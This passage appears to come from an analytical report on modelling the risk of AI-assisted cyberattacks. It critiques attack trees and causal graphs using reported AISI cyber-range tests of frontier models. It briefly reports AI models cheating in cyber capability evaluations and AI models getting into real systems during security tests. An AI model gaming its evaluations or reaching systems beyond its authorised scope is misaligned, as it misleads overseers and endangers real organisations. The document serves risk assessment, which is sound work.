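Even if analysts found every route known today, they would still have to make assumptions about how attacks proceed along them. Attack trees and causal graphs share most of these assumptions, and recent AI models violate several. Published fixes exist for some of the violated assumptions, but they usually fit a graph more easily than a tree and usually require data that nobody has collected.

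### A fixed list of steps

Neither diagram can contain a step that its makers didn't think to include. Test results published on 1 December 2026 indicated unusually directly what specialists can miss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier simulated networks contained a weak path for AI models to find, but according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new one has stronger security and no deliberately planted route. The abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a "threat-modelled" network whose security design had been reviewed.

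OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

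AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the result therefore doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

The result matters for risk modelling because the network contained routes its designers had not planned, even though AISI had spent five months on it with a security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. An attack tree drawn from the designers' own threat model would probably have missed at least some of the paths the AI models took. The setup error weakens this evidence, because part of the way in came from a mistake rather than a gap in anyone's knowledge, although real networks contain mistakes too. The unplanned paths may also have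 consisted of familiar steps, so the result is better evidence of unlisted combinations of steps than of unknown steps.

A causal graph built from the same threat model as an attack tree would miss the same paths to harm. Residual terms and broad steps leave room for unknown paths without identifying them. If an AI model finds a new path in a cyber range, analysts can add it to their lists before a criminal uses it, but this works only for networks that somebody has simulated.

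### Indicators that keep their meaning

Key risk indicators have to stay informative as AI models improve. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks on which no AI model was yet close to a perfect score, so that their estimates would also cover future models. They set the late-2025 "state of the art" at 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. By July 2026 the best Cybench score was about 93%, more than four fifths of the way from 55% to the study's hypothetical "saturated" level.

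AISI's ranges have aged just as quickly. The Last Ones, the 32-step range that Anterola and colleagues relied on, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The April figures below come from AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports on the second model to finish the range, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* covers a newer version of Mythos Preview. The July result comes from The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

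| Results published (2026) | Range | AI model | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average 16 of 32 steps) |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (average 22 of 32 steps) |
| Spring | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| By July | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly the whole simulation |
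| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the maximum on one cyber range, The Last Ones, and 0% on the next, Zero Energy. An indicator based on The Last Ones would show little difference between it and GPT-6 Astra, while one based on Zero Energy would jump from 0% to 100%. Neither indicator gives experts the intermediate levels they need to relate capability to risk. The 100% score is also imprecise, since 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

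Murray and colleagues also assumed that tasks can be put in order of difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, casts doubt on that. On Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any of the Elite challenges, the top category. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which would not happen if a model that could solve a harder task could also solve every easier one.

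A score also depends on the test conditions. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. It also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the ability the task was meant to test.

One repair is to replace a saturated test with a harder one, but two AI models solved Zero Energy, a range that took five months to build, the first time AISI tested them. Experts would also have to make new estimates for each replacement. Another repair is to measure the length of task an AI model can complete, which has no maximum. But Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of this length's doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth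 by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 5.9.

In the published models, this assumption hurts graphs more than trees. SaferAI's benchmark score has arrows to many steps, so a stale score distorts all of them at once. A tree whose leaves are estimated separately goes out of date more gradually, unless the analyst bases those estimates on the same score.

### Steps that improve separately

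A more capable AI model may improve every step of an attack at once, but analysts often estimate its effect on each step as if the effects were unrelated. The step probabilities that Anterola and colleagues borrowed for a ransomware attack multiply to an 8.4% chance of success. If AI halved the chance of failure at only the weakest step, from 50% to 25%, the attack would succeed 12.5% of the time. If AI halved the chance of failure at every step, the attack would succeed 33% of the time.

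Uncertainty about the AI model also means that the estimates for all the steps may be too low together. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages. Their formula allows for it, since each probability is supposed to be conditional on success at the earlier stages, but the numbers they use don't account for it. They also treat the probabilities on different pathways as independent, so their model can't represent a year in which one new capability makes several kinds of crime easier.

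An analyst who asks an expert about dependence pair by pair needs *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 answers for *n* parameters, or 45 for ten parameters. The answers must also be consistent. If the expert gives a correlation of 0.9 between *A* and *B*, and 0.9 between *B* and *C*, the correlation between *A* and *C* can't be lower than 0.62. An expert who judges 45 pairs one by one will easily break limits like this, and the analyst then has to adjust answers the expert didn't mean to change.

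SaferAI avoids most of these judgements by using the benchmark score as a common cause. Murray and colleagues also draw all the values in a given simulation from the same expert, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. Both measures help, but the network has two benchmark scores and neither has a parent, so if an analyst enters a range for each score instead of a known value, the calculation treats them as independent. In practice, an AI model that does well on one will probably do well on the other.

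In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues accept that Bayesian networks are hard to scale because the computation grows and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers. A graph can at least record the dependence once somebody has estimated it. An ordinary attack tree cannot represent it, so this assumption is a bigger problem for trees.

### Success or failure only

Murray and colleagues give each tactic two possible results, success and failure, and an attack succeeds only if every tactic does. They call this a first-order approximation. It doesn't represent partial success, such as mapping part of a network or stealing some of the data, or steps that make success more likely but aren't essential.

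A yes-or-no score can hide a lot of partial progress, as the April results on The Last Ones show. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps over ten runs. Three runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A model that counts only full attacks treats those seven as complete failures, along with every run by Claude Opus 4.6. Real attackers may still profit from such runs, since a person could take over where the AI stopped or sell the access it had gained to another gang.

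Partial success at one step also changes the odds that later steps succeed. In an invented example, step *A* succeeds fully 30% of the time, succeeds partly 40% of the time and fails the other 30%. Step *B* succeeds 80% of the time after full success at *A*, 40% after partial success and never after failure.

*P*(*B*) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 40%

An analyst who counts only full success at *A* gets 24%. One who also counts partial success, but still uses 80% for *B*, gets 56%. An expert could avoid both errors by giving the average chance of *B* after either kind of success, which is 57%. This method fails if a third step also depends on how completely *A* succeeded.

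Repeated steps create a similar difficulty. An attacker may have to use the same tactic several times, and later attempts are often easier because the first has shown what works. Murray and colleagues ask experts for one probability that covers all the uses, deliberately accepting a less accurate answer in return for a simpler question.

Assuming that each step either succeeds or fails limits attack trees more than causal graphs. A Bayesian network can represent degrees of success by giving variables more than two values, although its probability tables then grow quickly. A step with two parents needs four probabilities if all three variables have two values, but 18 if they have three. The gates of a standard attack tree accept only true or false, so an analyst would have to split each degree of success into its own branch.

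### Attack volume and the number of attackers

SaferAI's models multiply the number of threat actors by the number of attempts each makes in a year. This works if a person can run only a limited number of attacks at once. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations in a month in 2025 had limited technical skills, and in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, AI carried out most of the operations. In both cases, human labour was a poor guide to the number of attacks.

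When AI does the work, the price of computing may be the limit instead. The median cost of compromising Zero Energy fell by about 60% between two OpenAI models released roughly two months apart, so the same budget would pay for two and a half times as many runs. Open-weight models can be much cheaper. The Decoder reports that a standard-length test on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the attacks weren't equally good.

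There is some sign of the effect outside the laboratory. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen this rise since September. The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It says none of the weaknesses involved are new, which fits an increase in attacks along old routes better than the appearance of new routes.

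Some attempts have no criminal behind them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from four developers, including OpenAI and Google, got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. These incidents were not misuse, because nobody intended the harm, but a model that counts threat actors would put the number of such incidents at zero.

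Attacks still depend partly on people. Someone has to choose profitable victims, collect the money and hide it. These tasks may limit crime for profit more than computing power does, but they matter less for sabotage.

Anterola and colleagues partly address this problem by counting "attack-equivalent volume", the number of independent attempts or opportunities in a year, regardless of how many people are behind them. But they still calculate the extra volume as a fraction of the baseline volume, such as 20% more phishing, and past volume is a poor starting point if computing budgets limit the number of attacks.

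An attack tree describes a single attempt, so the number of attempts has to be calculated separately. A causal graph can include that number as a variable, with arrows to it from the price of computing and the availability of AI models. The assumption is therefore a bigger problem for trees, although nobody has yet published the figures such a causal graph would need.

### Attackers and defenders who react

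A basic attack tree and a causal graph run in one direction, with no loops, but attackers change their methods when defences improve, and defenders respond to attacks. Both sides now use AI to do so. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Officials had seen no matching rise in exploitation when the article appeared in early November.

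Analysts could read this as reassurance or as a delay. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. The later report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks supports that prediction, though such attacks might partly replace older kinds. Range results can't settle the question. AISI said its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had no defenders either.

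One published response is the time-sliced network, usually called a dynamic Bayesian network, which Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa introduced in 1989. It treats every variable as Nadkarni and Shenoy treated the accident record, with a separate copy for each period and arrows that run only within a period or forwards in time. Attacks in January can then influence patching in February, which influences attacks in March. If *x*ₜ stands for the values of all the variables in period *t*, the probability of a whole history up to period *T* is

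*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*_T) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*_T | *x*_T₋₁)

Modelling ten variables monthly for 24 months requires 240 copies, one of each variable for each month. This is manageable if the same probability tables apply every month, because the analyst then fills in only the first month and one set of tables for moving from each month to the next. With AI, those tables are likely to change. A month may also be too long a period, since attacker and defender may react to each other many times during a five-hour attack.

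Game models represent reactions more directly by letting each side choose based on what the other might do. Suppose a firm has two systems, *A* and *B*. A successful attack on *A* costs the firm $10 million, and a successful attack on *B* costs it $5 million. The firm can watch only one system at a time, and an attack on the watched system always fails. In the past, 90% of attackers chose *A*.

An analyst who keeps that 90% fixed will recommend watching *A* all the time and predict a loss of 0.1 × $5 million = $0.5 million per attack. If attackers notice, they will all switch to *B*, and the loss will be $5 million per attack, ten times the prediction. If the firm instead watches *A* at random two thirds of the time, the expected loss is $3.3 million whichever system they attack, and no other plan guarantees a lower expected loss.

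To get this realism, the analyst must state what attackers want, what they know and how well they reason. The example also assumes that the attackers gain whatever the firm loses. Without that assumption, a game can have several stable outcomes, and the analyst may be unable to calculate which to expect. In adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed in 2009, the defender instead assigns probabilities to the attacker's choices. This again requires expert elicitation, and experts may know little about what attackers will choose.

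Attack trees can represent some interaction between attackers and defenders. Kordy and colleagues proved in 2010 that attack–defence trees are equivalent to a simple class of two-player games. But such a tree covers a fixed series of moves and counter-moves rather than a contest that goes on for years. The basic forms of both diagrams fail equally here, but time-sliced causal graphs handle the problem better than attack–defence trees do.

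### A baseline without AI

Uplift is measured against a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, and that world is becoming harder to observe. In Murray and colleagues' baseline, AI can't solve even the easiest task in their benchmarks. They report that GPT-4o was already solving 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, so the baseline fitted the years their data covered only because few attackers were using such models. An analyst starting the same work in 2027 would have no recent years in which that was true.

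Anterola and colleagues use the estimate of $500 billion a year as their no-AI baseline, but it dates from early 2026, after AI-assisted extortion and espionage had begun. Suppose $20 billion of it already came from AI. If a new AI model raised the total to $550 billion, an analyst using that baseline would report an uplift of $50 billion when the true figure was $70 billion. The range around the estimate is too wide for anyone to detect this error in the totals.

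Defenders' use of AI also distorts the comparison with a world without AI, because software in that world would lack the fixes that AI has helped to make. Old crime figures therefore reflect different software from today's, even after adjustment for inflation and the number of firms.

Some developers compare a new model with what attackers could get anyway. This "marginal" baseline is easier to observe, and there is a good argument for using it. Withholding a model doesn't remove recent open-weight models, which AISI found perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the baseline changes with every release. If ten successive models each raise expected harm by 10% over the last, each would stay within a 15% limit, but expected harm would grow to 2.6 times its original level.

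Randomised experiments can validly compare how people perform particular tasks with and without AI. But they don't measure how many criminals there are or how much those criminals earn. Volunteers who normally work with AI may also do worse without it than people who never had it.

A causal graph defines the baseline more clearly than an attack tree does, as the result of setting access to AI to "none". But this definition doesn't provide the missing data, so the lack of data is equally serious for both.

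### Rare, very large losses

Expected harm is an average, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a single piece of malware released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. An analyst with records of a thousand ordinary attacks might never have seen one nearly as damaging.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but still likely enough to matter. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*x*₀ ÷ *x*)^α for any *x* above a minimum loss *x*₀. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The average loss is α × *x*₀ ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. The following figures assume a minimum loss of $10,000.

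| α | Median loss | Average loss | Share of all losses from the costliest 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,100 | $20,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | $15,900 | $30,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | $18,800 | $110,000 | 66% |

The average loss differs by more than a factor of five between the rows, but the median hardly differs, so an expert who has seen only typical cases has little basis for choosing between them.

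SaferAI's method makes extreme losses easy to miss. Murray and colleagues note that experts tend to report the most likely value rather than the average. The team therefore asked for the most likely value, *m*, together with a range, and fitted a PERT distribution, which has a lower bound *a* and an upper bound *b*. Its mean is

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

If *a* is $10,000, *m* is $50,000 and *b* is $1 million, the mean is about $202,000, four times the most likely value, which is a sensible correction for skew. But the distribution assigns no probability to losses above *b*. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss would add $1 million to the mean, about five times the original figure. The experts can allow for such a loss by raising the upper end of their range, but only if they think of it. Murray and colleagues chose bounded distributions partly to exclude impossible values.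 With an unbounded distribution, the mean could depend mainly on a guess about the tail.

The human panel's results are already skewed in this way. For ransomware against small companies, the headline figure (the mean total risk) was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values. The simulated experts' distribution was much less skewed, so the two groups differ partly over how bad the worst cases could be, and neither has much evidence about that.

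The Monte Carlo method already lets analysts report the chance of exceeding a given loss alongside the mean, and they can model extreme events as separate scenarios. Insurers fit special distributions to their largest claims, but this requires a record of large claims, which does not yet exist for AI-assisted attacks. Analysts assign a loss to each outcome whichever diagram they use, so heavy-tailed losses make estimates from both trees and graphs less reliable.
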